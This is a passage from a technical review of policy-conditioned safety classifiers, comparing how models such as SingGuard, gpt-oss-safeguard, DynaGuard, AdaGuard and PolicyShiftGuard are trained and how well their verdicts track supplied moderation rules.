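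This result weakens the simple argument from the six-row dataset, which shows that a model can reach a lower loss by using the policy, but not that training will find such a model. It does not contradict CoPE's success, because the two models were trained differently and handle different kinds of content. PolicyShiftGuard's second stage continued training only briefly, on 3,816 examples with a separate set of policies, whereas CoPE learned from contradictory policies throughout.

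After the full second stage, the larger model judged both halves of a pair correctly 70.4% of the time under policies held back from training, up from 57.5%. But under policies like those it was trained on, its success rate dropped from 83.1% to 73.8%. An operator with one stable policy that resembles the training data might do better with the model from the first stage.

To label images, Song and colleagues had three models answer factual questions about each one, such as whether it shows a weapon or a medical setting. A majority vote settled disagreements, and a program applied each policy's rules to the answers. The same answers can therefore be used to label images under any number of policies, and when an image's label changes from one policy to another, the cause is known. But the program cannot correct mistakes in the answers, and the method resembles the descriptive labelling that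 made human labels too strict in the experiment with dress codes and school meals. When people judged a sample of the test images under the policies, they agreed with the program's labels 88% to 90% of the time.

### SingGuard and edited rules

In June 2026, researchers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, released SingGuard, which they trained on a much larger scale, with about 2.5 million text samples and 600,000 samples with images. According to *SingGuard*, classifiers tend to link surface features of the content to a fixed label, and adding a new policy to the prompt does not break that link. Part of the training data therefore shows the same content under different rules.

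To make these rows, the team edited existing rules and relabeled each item under the edited policy. They widened or narrowed a rule, added an exemption, changed the evidence or intent it required, or changed its priority over other rules. An unsafe item can become safe when an exemption covers it, and a safe one can become unsafe when a rule expands. The team also kept cases where the edit didn't change the label, so the model could not learn that an unusual policy always reverses it.

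The model is also trained on several forms of each policy: the full list of rules, part of the list, several rules merged into one, or a single rule unrelated to the item. When the only rule is unrelated, the correct answer is "safe", even if the content would break the default policy. Without such examples, a classifier could learn to flag anything that looks harmful and pick whichever rule fits best. One sample output shows the difference between matching a rule's topic and breaking the rule. The policy includes a rule about wildlife near water, and the item is a photograph of a rhinoceros beside a pool. SingGuard's output links the rule to the scene but does not treat an ordinary photograph as a violation.

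Finally, a language model generated rules outside the taxonomy, such as ones on legal or financial advice. Other models checked that each rule was general and that the label followed from it. Ant Group's researchers acknowledge that these checks cannot remove every bias of the models that generated the data.

SingGuard was tested on 2,000 examples with changed rules, 500 for each combination of old and new verdict. Its average accuracy was 0.7415 when it reasoned before answering, compared with 0.6465 for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model of the same size. The improvement varied widely across the four combinations.

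| Default policy → supplied policy | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard | SingGuard's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation → violation | 0.524 | 0.758 | 121 |
| Permitted → permitted | 0.944 | 0.916 | 42 |
| Violation → permitted | 0.738 | 0.722 | 139 |
| Permitted → violation | 0.380 | 0.570 | 215 |
| Average or total | 0.6465 | 0.7415 | 517 |

The most common error is missing a new ban. When a new rule banned content that the default policy allows, SingGuard missed 43% of it. It also missed 24% of the content that both the default policy and the supplied policy ban. These misses are also failures to enforce a new rule, because the test replaces the familiar rule with a new one that covers the content.

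SingGuard also did not improve at letting content through once the policy no longer banned it. It still flagged 28% of such items, slightly more than the general model did. Accuracy rose from 45% to 66% across the two groups where the right answer is "violation" and fell from 84% to 82% across the two where it is "permitted", so the entire gain came from flagging more violations. A model that had simply become more willing to flag would show some of the same pattern, although it would probably have lost more accuracy on permitted content.

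Qwen3-32B-Thinking, a general reasoning model about four times the size of SingGuard and not trained as a guard model, scored 0.7085 on the same test. SingGuard scored 0.7090 after training on labelled examples and gained the rest of its final score through reinforcement learning, which OpenAI also used for its policy-conditioned classifier.

### Rewarding the verdict

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. The model takes a policy and the content to judge, and writes out its reasoning before giving a conclusion. A developer can read the reasoning to see how the model interpreted the policy. If the interpretation of a rule is wrong, the developer can reword that rule and try again. According to OpenAI's model card, developers can also set how much the model reasons, but they should not show the raw reasoning to ordinary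 users.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes the gpt-oss-safeguard models as versions of gpt-oss, the company's open general models, trained further to reason from a supplied policy. They follow the approach of Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. According to the models' announcement, OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by giving it policies and content to label, and rewarding it when its verdict matched the judgment of human experts.

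To teach reasoning with the objective above, the developer must supply written reasoning for each example. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own reasoning, and training increases the probability of whatever reasoning led to a rewarded verdict. The aim is to maximise the average of r(y, y*) over the reasoning and verdicts (z, y) that the model generates from P and x, where r is the reward, y* is the experts' verdict and z is the reasoning.

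OpenAI says that this taught Safety Reasoner to work out how a policy leads to a judgment, but the reward depends only on the verdict. If the experts' verdicts match the ones the model would have given without the policy, reasoning that ignores the policy gets the same reward, as in the four-row dataset. The training therefore has to include policies that lead to different verdicts from the ones the model would give without them. OpenAI does not say in its announcement how often Safety Reasoner's training included such policies.

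### Rewarding the name of the rule

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, published a similar method in more detail. Their training data combines 19 taxonomies with a total of 167 policies, some of them drawn from universities and technology companies' staff rules. The model has to give a verdict and also name the category that the item violates. For each answer the reward is

R = R_format × (α₁ R_safety + α₂ R_category).

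R_safety is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, and R_category does the same for the category. The weights α₁ and α₂ add up to 1. R_format is 0 if the answer breaks the required format, which makes the whole reward 0. It is 0.5 if the answer follows the format but rambles after the reasoning.

For every item, the model writes several answers, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If six of eight answers earn 1 and two earn 0, the average is 0.75. The six good answers then score +0.25 and become more likely, while the two bad ones score −0.75 and become less likely. If all eight earn the same reward, every score is 0 and the item does not change the model. Items that the model always gets right from habit therefore drop out of training automatically, and the difficult ones have more influence.

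In GSPR, Li and colleagues show the model a random selection of categories from a taxonomy but, unlike in CoPE and SingGuard, they always include the category that an unsafe item violates. An unsafe item therefore stays unsafe whichever selection the model sees, so the model can learn the verdict without using the policies. It still needs the policies to name the category, because taxonomies name and divide harms differently.

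The results fit this account. The table shows the accuracy of four versions of Qwen3-8B on new items from taxonomies used in training. RSafe is an earlier training method that uses a fixed list of policies, and the researchers repeated it on their own data.

| Version | Verdict correct | Category correct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 83.9% | 72.1% |
| RSafe, fixed list | 84.0% | 21.7% |
| Varied lists, no category reward | 84.4% | 66.0% |
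| Full GSPR | 86.4% | 77.9% |

The verdicts hardly changed, but the ability to name the right category varied greatly. Training with a fixed list removed most of the general model's ability to do this. Part of this drop may have occurred because RSafe's training never requires a category, whereas GSPR's prompt does. On four test sets with unfamiliar taxonomies, full GSPR raised Qwen3-8B's verdict scores from 92.7% to 93.1% and its category scores from 76.5% to 79.9%. This is evidence that the model learned to match content to unfamiliar category descriptions. It is little evidence of whether the model would change "unsafe" to "safe" when an operator removes a rule, because GSPR's training never required that.

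Before reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues trained GSPR on 1,383 sample explanations written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that was given the correct answers. Without these samples or the format and category rewards, Qwen3-8B's answers grew to an average of 1,374 words, and almost a third of them mixed English with Chinese. With the samples and all the rewards, the average was 78 words. Rewarding only correct verdicts evidently does little to control the length or language of a model's answers.

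Researchers disagree about whether reasoning helps a classifier apply a policy. Song and colleagues trained versions of PolicyShiftGuard that reasoned before answering, and the larger one reached an average F1 of 64.6%, compared with 76.9% for the version that answered at once. Only the version without reasoning had the pair penalty in its second stage, but the reasoning version was already 8.9 points behind after the first stage. SingGuard, by contrast, was more accurate on changed rules when it reasoned (0.7415) than when it did not (0.7195).

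SingGuard's first word is a provisional verdict, and after ordinary training the reasoning that followed could end up justifying that verdict instead of checking it. During reinforcement learning, Ant Group's researchers therefore excluded the first word from the update and rewarded only the final answer, so that reasoning which corrected a wrong first verdict could receive the full reward. For AdaGuard, reinforcement learning made little difference. On Feng and colleagues' own test, the accuracy of its largest version rose from 88.4% to 89.5%, while that of the middle-sized version fell from 89.9% to 89.3%. Small differences in how they ran the two evaluations could account for changes of this size.

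## Accuracy when the policy is new or has changed

A classifier that follows supplied policies should stay accurate under rules its developers never thought of. Hoover and colleagues give the example of Air Canada, which a tribunal held responsible for refunds its chatbot had mistakenly offered. No standard taxonomy of harms covers unauthorised refunds, so the researchers built DynaBench, a dataset of chatbot conversations governed by rules such as "Do not give discounts" or "Do not discuss religion", and used it to train and test DynaGuard.

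### Rules outside the usual taxonomies

The researchers wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, removed the unclear ones, and combined the rest into 40,000 policies. For each policy, a language model wrote a conversation between a fictional company's chatbot and a customer, who sometimes tried to talk the chatbot into breaking a rule. To label a conversation, GPT-4o compared it with one rule at a time, because language models judge single rules more reliably than long lists. The classifier has the harder task of reading the whole policy and deciding whether the chatbot broke any part of it. People who checked 743 of the more difficult training examples agreed with 92.6% of the labels.

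The test set contains 543 conversations, and none of its rules appear in the training data. For each test case, the researchers picked a type of damage to a business and a way for a classifier to fail, such as miscounting or missing a violation that only becomes clear over several turns. They wrote a policy and a short description of how the chatbot follows or breaks it, and used a language model to help turn the description into a conversation. Some policies ban language that ordinary taxonomies permit, while others permit language that a classifier might wrongly flag, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting. The median test policy has 10 rules and the longest has 91.

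Hoover and colleagues trained DynaGuard on 40,000 DynaBench examples and 40,000 examples from four public safety datasets, which they rewrote as simple policies. The table compares DynaGuard's F1 scores (in percent) with those of three guard models that have fixed taxonomies and two general models. One of the general models, Qwen3-8B, was the starting point for DynaGuard-8B.

| Model | Average of six standard safety sets | DynaBench |
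|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.1 | 73.1 |
| GuardReasoner-8B (fixed taxonomy) | 81.5 | 22.0 |
| WildGuard (fixed taxonomy) | 80.0 | 20.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 (fixed taxonomy) | 72.1 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini (general) | 76.9 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-8B (general) | 68.8 | 60.7 |

On the standard sets, DynaGuard is about as good as the best fixed-taxonomy models. On DynaBench, it is more than 50 points ahead of all three fixed-taxonomy models but only 3 points ahead of GPT-4o-mini, a small general model. Most of the gap therefore comes from the ability to apply an arbitrary rule, which the fixed-taxonomy models have lost or never had. Putting the policy in the prompt did not close the gap. Llama Guard 3 received the rules under a custom category called "Policy Violations" and still scored lowest.

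A rerun of DynaBench by Feng and colleagues shows that such low scores can come from missed violations. They gave the policies to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which flagged only six of the 543 conversations. All six were violations, but it missed the other 261 of the 267 in the test set. Qwen3Guard's own nine categories treat an unauthorised discount, for example, as harmless, so the low F1 reflects different rules more than poor classification.

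F1 can also make a classifier look better than it is on this test. About half of the conversations are violations, so a classifier that flagged everything would reach an F1 of 65.9%, higher than Qwen3-8B and only 7 points below DynaGuard-8B. Accuracy is more informative here. In Feng and colleagues' rerun, DynaGuard-8B classified 80.1% of conversations correctly, compared with 49.2% for flagging everything. This gap is still weak evidence that DynaGuard uses the rules, because a classifier that uses only word counts scores almost perfectly on DynaBench.

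In a second experiment, Hoover and colleagues used IFEval instead of DynaBench's conversations. IFEval tests whether language models obey precise requirements for an answer, and they gave its instructions to each guard model as a policy. When the guard model found a violation, the chatbot tried again with the guard model's explanation in its prompt. DynaGuard raised the chatbot's accuracy from 57.3% to 63.8%, while Llama Guard 3 and GuardReasoner each lowered it by about half a point.

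### Training on harms or on policies

DynaGuard's training data mixes standard safety examples with DynaBench policies. To separate their effects, the researchers trained versions of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on different data and tested each on DynaBench and on WildGuard's test set of conventional harms. All the trained versions also received the same amount of reinforcement learning on the same kind of data. The scores are again F1 in percent.

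| Labelled training examples | WildGuard test | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| 40,000 safety | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| 40,000 DynaBench | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| 20,000 of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |
| 40,000 of each | 74.5 | 71.8 |

Training on DynaBench's varied policies raised the score on WildGuard, which covers standard harms, by 27 points, even though the DynaBench training data contains no taxonomy of harms. Training on standard harms raised the DynaBench score by less than 7 points. A model that learns to apply rules can treat "no hateful content" as another rule, but learning to recognise hateful content doesn't teach a model to apply other rules, such as one about discounts.

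However, neither mixture matched the specialised versions at their own tasks. The version trained on 40,000 examples of each kind had as much relevant data as either specialist, but it scored 5.1 points lower on WildGuard and 3.6 points lower on DynaBench. An operator who only needs to detect standard harms loses some accuracy by choosing a model that also handles arbitrary policies. The exact size of this loss is uncertain because differences of a few points may come from chance variation between training runs. For example, doubling the mixed data lowered the WildGuard score from 77.2 to 74.5, even though it also doubled the number of safety examples.

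The benefit of reasoning also depended on whether the model had trained on the kind of policy being tested. A version trained on DynaBench verdicts alone, without sample reasoning or reinforcement learning, scored 75.9 on DynaBench, as high as the version with both. On WildGuard, which uses a different kind of policy, it scored 53.2, compared with 68.0 for the version with both.

### New policies about familiar harms

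Rewording a policy does not make it new in substance. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), at the bank Capital One, trained a guard model called AdaGuard (unrelated to Feng and colleagues' AdaGuard, a model for agents). Capital One's model checks a user's message against a list of policies and gives a verdict on each. To test it, the researchers reserved 20 categories from public safety datasets before generating any training policies, then had language models write several descriptions of each category.

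So none of the policies in this test appear in the training data for Capital One's AdaGuard, yet fixed-taxonomy models did fairly well. WildGuard reached an F1 of 77.5% and Llama Guard 3 73.7%, far above their DynaBench scores. DynaGuard-8B was barely ahead of WildGuard, at 79.4%. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard reached 86.7%, AdaGuard 88.2%, and Gemma 4, a larger general model from Google, 88.8%.

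The scoring probably explains much of the fixed-taxonomy models' success. A message counts as a violation if it breaks any policy on its list, and the policies come from ordinary safety categories. A model will therefore often be right if it classifies messages as harmful or harmless without using the list. Identifying which policies a message breaks is harder. When the researchers scored the verdict on each policy separately, AdaGuard's F1 was 80.1%. It was about 90% on message-policy pairs they had classed as easy, but 63.5% on the hard ones, where three language models tended to disagree.

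Kazemi Rad and colleagues also report a large advantage for gpt-oss-safeguard on standard safety sets, with an average F1 of 91.2% compared with 78.9% for WildGuard. That comparison is doubtful because the figures seem to come from two different tasks. On four of the five sets, WildGuard's scores are identical to those that Hoover and colleagues published for judging chatbots' replies, but Kazemi Rad and colleagues say they tested their own models on users' messages.

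### Agents' records and another developer's test

Feng and colleagues tested their AdaGuard on AdaptiveSafety, a set of 1,000 items with policies of 1 to 100 rules. Most of the items are records of agents' actions, and half break a rule. They also ran AdaGuard on DynaBench, and ran other developers' models on both sets, which shows how well each kind of training transfers. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score about 50 on either set.

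| Model | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5 | 76.8 |
| AdaGuard-0.6B | 82.6 | 51.4 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 58.9 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1 | 83.1 |
| Jev | 82.4 | 83.6 |

AdaGuard-8B and DynaGuard-8B each beat the other on their own developer's test, but their scores drop by 13 and 16 points, respectively, on the other's. The smallest AdaGuard is right on 82.6% of AdaptiveSafety items but does no better than guessing on DynaBench, although it receives the policy in both cases. It evidently learned to handle one family of policies and records, not to apply written rules in general.

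GPT-5.2 and Jev, a commercial model that returns a separate probability for each rule, beat both specialists on DynaBench. On AdaptiveSafety, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of violations but flagged about 42% of the items that broke no rule. An operator whose policies differ from those a guard model was trained on may therefore do better with a strong general model, but needs to check whether it tends to miss violations or flag acceptable content. Feng and colleagues ran each evaluation only once and used different prompts for different models, so small gaps in the table mean little.

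Longer policies did not noticeably hurt AdaGuard-8B. With 51 to 100 rules, its accuracy was 88.4%, about 1 point below its overall accuracy. The items with these longer policies also differ from the others in content, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of length. Hoover and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen3's accuracy on DynaBench fell as policies grew from a single rule to more than 40.

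Naming the broken rules is a stricter test than detecting that something is wrong. AdaGuard-8B named exactly the right set of rules for 77.1% of the 1,000 AdaptiveSafety items, but half of those items broke no rules, so the right answer for them was an empty set. Its published precision and recall imply that it correctly cleared 484 of these 500 items, which leaves 287 exact answers among the 500 violations, or 57%. The same calculation gives 47% for GPT-5.2. A company that uses the named rules to explain a block to a customer or choose a penalty would often act on an incomplete or wrong list.

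### One image under several policies

Song and colleagues built PolicyShiftBench alongside PolicyShiftGuard. The benchmark reuses each image under different policies. Its 2,000 test cases use only 265 images, 262 of which are violations under some policies and permitted under others. The 28 policies cover seven kinds of risk in settings such as social media, medical education, journalism and family services. Each prompt contains seven policies, one for each kind of risk, and an image is a violation if any of them bans it.

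The main measure is the share of matched pairs, like those in PolicyShiftGuard's training, that a model judges correctly under both policies. A model that always gives an image the same verdict scores zero, and guessing at random under each policy would score 25% on average. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, an image guard model, had an average F1 of 59.2% but got only 3.2% of pairs right. GPT-5.4 had a slightly lower F1, 57.8%, but got 45.5% of pairs right. The two models have similar F1 scores, but only GPT-5.4 changes its verdicts much when the policy changes.

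Every specialised image guard model that Song and colleagues tested, apart from their own, scored below 11% on pairs. Larger general models did better, but Qwen2.5-VL still reached only 27.4% with 72 billion parameters, up from 4.8% with 7 billion. PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which is built on the 7-billion-parameter version, reached 72.1%.

PolicyShiftGuard was more accurate than Gemini 3 Flash, a general model from Google, under policies like those in its training data (86.3% compared with 70.1%). Under new policies, its accuracy fell to 69.9%, while Gemini's was 78.3%. PolicyShiftGuard still got more pairs right under the new policies (70.4% compared with 55.9%), so it was better at reversing a verdict but worse at judging individual cases. As with AdaGuard and DynaGuard, special training helped a lot on familiar policies, but its benefit on new policies was much less certain.

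SafeEditBench, from *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, applies five complete policies to the same 62 pairs of images. In each pair, an editing model has removed the harmful detail from one copy, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. The most permissive policy allows every image, and the strictest bans even kissing, so 59% of the images violate it. Human annotators labelled every image under each policy.

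The researchers trained a general model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. After ordinary training on the most permissive policy, the model called everything safe and scored zero on the other four. Every label in that training set was "safe", so it could hardly have taught the model anything else, and the result is weak evidence for the researchers' claim that guard models cannot generalise across policies. Training on the strictest policy is a fairer test, and it showed some overfitting but not a general collapse. The model's F1 on that policy rose from 70% to 84%, its accuracy on the most permissive policy fell from 47% to 41%, and its other three scores changed by less than 4 points.

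Comparing finished models gives better evidence for their claim. QwenGuard-7B, trained on a fixed taxonomy, scored 84.6% on the test that accompanies its training data and 32.8% on SafeEditBench. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 57.1% and 48.7% on the same tests. Reinforcement learning on QwenGuard's training data produced more balanced scores of 71.8% and 45.6%, but the SafeEditBench score was still slightly below the untrained model's. PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which learned from many policies, reached 61.7% on SafeEditBench in Song and colleagues' tests.

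### Supplying a rule and training on it

None of these tests compares the two ways of teaching one classifier the same rule. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a dataset that covers 13 language settings. The researchers used GPT-5 to extract safety rules from 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI, then generated requests and replies that break or respect each rule. Five language models judged every item against its rule, and the researchers kept only items on which at least four agreed. Individual human annotators agreed with the labels 88% of the time for simple requests, but only 73% for chatbots' replies, which the researchers had deliberately made borderline.

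The team trained a policy-conditioned classifier, BabelGuard-7B, in two stages to simulate a policy update. The first stage left out a random 10% of the rules. The second added examples for those rules, along with about five examples for each old rule so the model would not forget them. Afterwards, BabelGuard had an F1 of 0.97 on simple requests and 0.90 on disguised ones, for both old and new rules. This suggests that a developer can add rules without repeating the whole training run. The result is weak evidence about the benefit of supplying a policy, because the update changed the model's weights.

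The effect of the text is clearer from a test that Zhao and colleagues ran between the two stages, when the model had seen no training examples for the missing rules. They gave it items about those rules, with and without the relevant rule in the prompt, and did the same with the finished model. The table averages F1 over simple requests, disguised requests and replies.

| | Rule not in the input | Rule in the input |
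|---|---|---|
| Before training on the rule | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| After training on the rule | 0.79 | 0.84 |

Supplying the text of an unfamiliar rule raised F1 by 0.14, and false alarms became rarer, so the model was not simply flagging more. Training on examples of the rule without supplying its text raised F1 slightly more, by 0.18. After that training, supplying the text added only 0.05. The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the upper row covers only the rules left out of the first stage and the lower row covers all rules.

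The better method depended on the kind of content, which the averages do not show. On simple requests, training without the policy text gave an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.83 for the policy text without training. On replies, training gave 0.54 and the policy text gave 0.59. BabelSafe's training data contains requests but no replies. Training examples seem to help most with items that resemble them, while the policy text also helps with kinds of content that the examples do not cover.

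### When labels are plentiful

OpenAI has published few accuracy figures for gpt-oss-safeguard. The table below, from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), compares it with OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner and with general models. In the first test, a model receives several policies at once and must give the right verdict on every one. The other two tests use public datasets of conventional harms: a moderation set OpenAI released in 2022, and ToxicChat, a set of messages to an open chatbot. All figures are percentages.

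| Model | All policies right | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |

The 46.3% score understates accuracy on individual policies, because one wrong verdict makes the whole answer count as wrong. If there were ten policies and errors were independent, it would mean about 93% accuracy on each. Training gpt-oss to follow policies improved this score by 14 points, but improved F1 on the two sets of conventional harms by only about 3 points. Qwen3Guard, which has a fixed taxonomy, had F1 scores of 81% and 83% on the same two sets in its loose mode. The comparison is rough because the prompts and policies differed, but it gives no sign that supplying a policy helps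 much on conventional harms.

OpenAI gives no figures for its finding that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat gpt-oss-safeguard, but BabelSafe allows a rough check. Zhao and colleagues trained a small classifier, BabelGuard-1.5B, to answer "safe" or "unsafe" with no rule in its input. They trained one version on BabelSafe's 31,000 training examples alone and another on those plus 50,000 examples from two other safety datasets. They compared the small classifier's F1 scores with those of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which received the relevant rule with each item.

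| Classifier | Simple requests | Disguised requests | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard-1.5B, BabelSafe labels only | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| BabelGuard-1.5B, with 50,000 other labels | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, given the rule | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.61 |

A classifier less than a tenth the size of gpt-oss-safeguard, trained on 31,000 relevant labels, was more accurate on both kinds of request. Both models had an advantage in this test. The small classifier's training examples came from the same rules and templates as the test items, and gpt-oss-safeguard received only the relevant rule instead of having to find it in a long policy. The small classifier missed 86% of violations in replies, which were absent from the BabelSafe training data.

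Adding 50,000 labels from other datasets made the small classifier worse on requests, and its F1 on disguised requests fell from 0.88 to 0.70. Those labels follow other taxonomies, which a classifier can't tell apart without a policy in its input. So the number of labels an operator has is a poor guide to accuracy unless the labels follow the operator's own policy and cover the kinds of content the classifier will judge.

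When OpenAI announced gpt-oss-safeguard, it recommended the model for harms that are new or changing, for developers who lack enough examples to train a classifier for each risk, and for subjects too nuanced for small classifiers. The measurements support the first two uses. A shop that writes a rule about discounts has no labelled violations on the first day, and a company serving hundreds of customers with different policies can't collect 31,000 labels for each. Nuance is a weaker reason on its own, because OpenAI suggests in its technical report training a dedicated classifier for "more complex risks" when accuracy matters most. The two recommendations are consistent if a written policy works better only until good labels exist. For standard harms, public datasets already supply many thousands of labels, and DynaGuard led WildGuard by about 1 point on those harms.

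## Tests of whether the verdict depends on the written rule

Qwen3Guard has a fixed taxonomy and never sees an operator's rules, yet it does well on a test of whether a rule has been broken. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested it on OmniCompliance, a set of cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy. Each case pairs a rule with a short scenario that complies with it or violates it. Qwen3Guard received only the scenario and reached an AUROC of 0.908. LPG-4B, a policy-conditioned guard model, also received the rule and reached 0.943. LPG-4B could therefore have scored nearly as high without using the rule.

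Readers can often guess the verdict from the scenario alone, because violations tend to sound wrong even to someone who hasn't seen the rule. If a company has kept personal data for 400 days, most readers will suspect a violation before they learn whether the limit is 90 days or 500. A classifier that has learned the same association is right about most ordinary cases, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it used the limit. Sadhu and colleagues call it rule blindness when a verdict stays the same after somebody removes or reverses the rule that should decide it.

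### Keeping the item and editing the policy

A rule-change test keeps the item the same and edits the policy so that the correct verdict changes. In the earlier gaming forum example, suppose the ban on talk of sexual organs is the only rule that covers the question "Why does one testicle hang lower than the other?" A tester could run the question under five versions of the policy.

| Version of the policy | Correct verdict |
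|---|---|
| Original | Violation |
| Ban removed | Permitted |
| Ban replaced by a rule allowing such questions | Permitted |
| Same rules in a different order | Violation |
| Unrelated rule added | Violation |

A classifier that ignores the policy still returns "violation" when the ban is removed or reversed, so it fails those tests. Reordering the rules or adding an unrelated one should not change the verdict. Without these controls, a classifier whose verdicts change at random whenever the prompt changes would seem to be following the rules.

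Removing a rule is a weaker test than reversing it, because after a removal a classifier can get the right answer by noticing that no rule mentions the subject. A reversed rule still mentions the subject, so the classifier has to work out what the rule allows.

Testing whether the verdict depends on the written rule requires changing the rule, not just the item being judged. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) describes a small model trained on pairs of situations that differ in one condition, such as whether an exception applies. The model got both halves of a pair right 98.7% of the time, compared with 30% for the version without this training. The researchers decline to call this rule-following because the model may have learned which conditions usually lead to which decisions, and they had not yet run the test in which only the rule changes.

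The tester also has to know that changing the rule changes the correct verdict. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) has a language model judge the facts of a legal case under each of two authorities, such as two articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. The same conduct can violate both articles, so an unchanged verdict may be correct. The study's cleanest measure therefore uses only cases where the correct outcomes under the two authorities differ.

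### Removing and reordering rules

*LPG*, the paper that introduced LPG-4B, reports two such tests on other developers' models. In the first, the researchers took conversations that violated a DynaBench policy and deleted only the violated rules from the policy, so the correct verdict became "safe".

| Model | F1 with the full policy | Verdict correctly turned safe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9% | 64% |
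| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 55.1% | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 56.6% | 36% |

DynaGuard-8B and Qwen3-4B with reasoning have almost the same F1. But after the violated rules were removed from the policy, DynaGuard still flagged 64% of the conversations, compared with 18% for Qwen3-4B.

The 64% for Qwen3-4B without reasoning is harder to interpret. The model's published scores imply that it caught at most about a third of the violations under the full policy. If the 64% includes conversations the model had never flagged, much of that figure may come from a tendency to answer "safe".

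When the researchers withheld the whole policy, all three models called nearly everything safe and their F1 fell below 6%. DynaGuard therefore needs a policy before it will flag much, but it often doesn't need the specific rule the conversation broke. *LPG* concludes that training on policies weakened an ability that general models retain. The comparison doesn't establish this, because DynaGuard-8B started from Qwen3-8B and the general models were versions of Qwen3-4B.

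The second test changed the order of the rules on GuardSet-X, another set of cases with written policies. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, a loss of 7.4 points before rounding. Qwen3-4B lost 2.8 points without reasoning and gained 0.4 with it. GuardReasoner-3B gained 6.4 points, which is also a failure because the order should make no difference. The large standard deviations of the consistency scores, which *LPG* cites as a sign that verdicts change arbitrarily, add no information beyond the scores themselves. If each verdict counts as either consistent or not, the score determines the standard deviation, which is about 34 points when 87% of verdicts are consistent.

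### Deleting the rule from ordinary cases

Sadhu and colleagues, at the company Lexsi Labs, wanted to repeat such tests across many models and datasets. They built a cheap detector for the purpose, called the Internal Compliance Score, which uses the activations of a language model, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text. They recorded the activations at the last token of each example, averaged them separately for compliant and violating examples, and took the direction from one average to the other:

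d = (ā₊ − ā₋) / ‖ā₊ − ā₋‖.

Here ā₊ is the average activation for compliant examples and ā₋ is the average for violating ones. The score of a new case x is a(x) · d, which measures how far its activations point in the compliant direction.

On OmniCompliance, this detector had an AUROC of 0.952 with the correct rule in the text and 0.955 without any rule. A rule from an unrelated area also gave 0.955. With the rule but no scenario, the AUROC dropped to 0.563. The result held for larger models from two families, with negligible losses in a few areas.

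This experiment shows more about OmniCompliance than about the detector. The labels stayed the same after the deletion and could be predicted from the scenario alone, so even a detector able to use the rule didn't need to. Testing that ability requires cases in which the scenario alone doesn't predict the label.

The researchers first built 208 pairs in which one scenario appears with a permissive rule and then with a prohibitive one. The scenario no longer predicts the label, but the rule now does, so a detector that distinguishes permissive rules from prohibitive ones can get every pair right without using the scenario.

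### Two rules crossed with two scenarios

Their final design varies both halves. In one example, a rule lets banks run simplified checks on dormant accounts with balances below a limit that depends on the type of account. A second rule swaps the two limits. In both scenarios, an invented bank has a dormant account containing $2,500.

| | Retail account, $2,500 | Institutional account, $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
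| Rule 1: retail limit $1,000, institutional limit $5,000 | Violation | Permitted |
| Rule 2: retail limit $5,000, institutional limit $1,000 | Permitted | Violation |

As in the example of the two sites, a classifier that uses only the scenario gets two of the four cells right. A classifier that uses only the rule also gets two right, because each rule appears once with each label.

Weighing the two halves separately and adding the results doesn't work either. Suppose a classifier gives each rule a score r and each scenario a score s, and flags a case when r + s is above a threshold t. To fill in the table correctly, it needs

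r₁ + s_retail > t and r₂ + s_inst > t,

r₁ + s_inst ≤ t and r₂ + s_retail ≤ t.

Adding the two inequalities in the first line gives r₁ + r₂ + s_retail + s_inst > 2t. Adding the two in the second line shows that the same sum is at most 2t, a contradiction. To get all four right, a classifier has to find the account type in the scenario, look up the limit for that type in the rule, and compare that limit with the balance.

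Sadhu and colleagues made 200 such sets of four, covering eight areas, including data protection, health privacy and cryptocurrency. A program computed the labels from the numbers, so no person or model had to judge the cases. The table gives each detector's AUROC and the share of sets in which it got all four cases right. Independent coin flips would give an AUROC of 0.5 and get all four right in 6.25% of sets.

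| Detector | AUROC | All four right |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, using rule and scenario | 0.500 | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.500 | at most 0.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.515 | at most 0.5% |
| LPG-4B | 0.535 | 1.0% |
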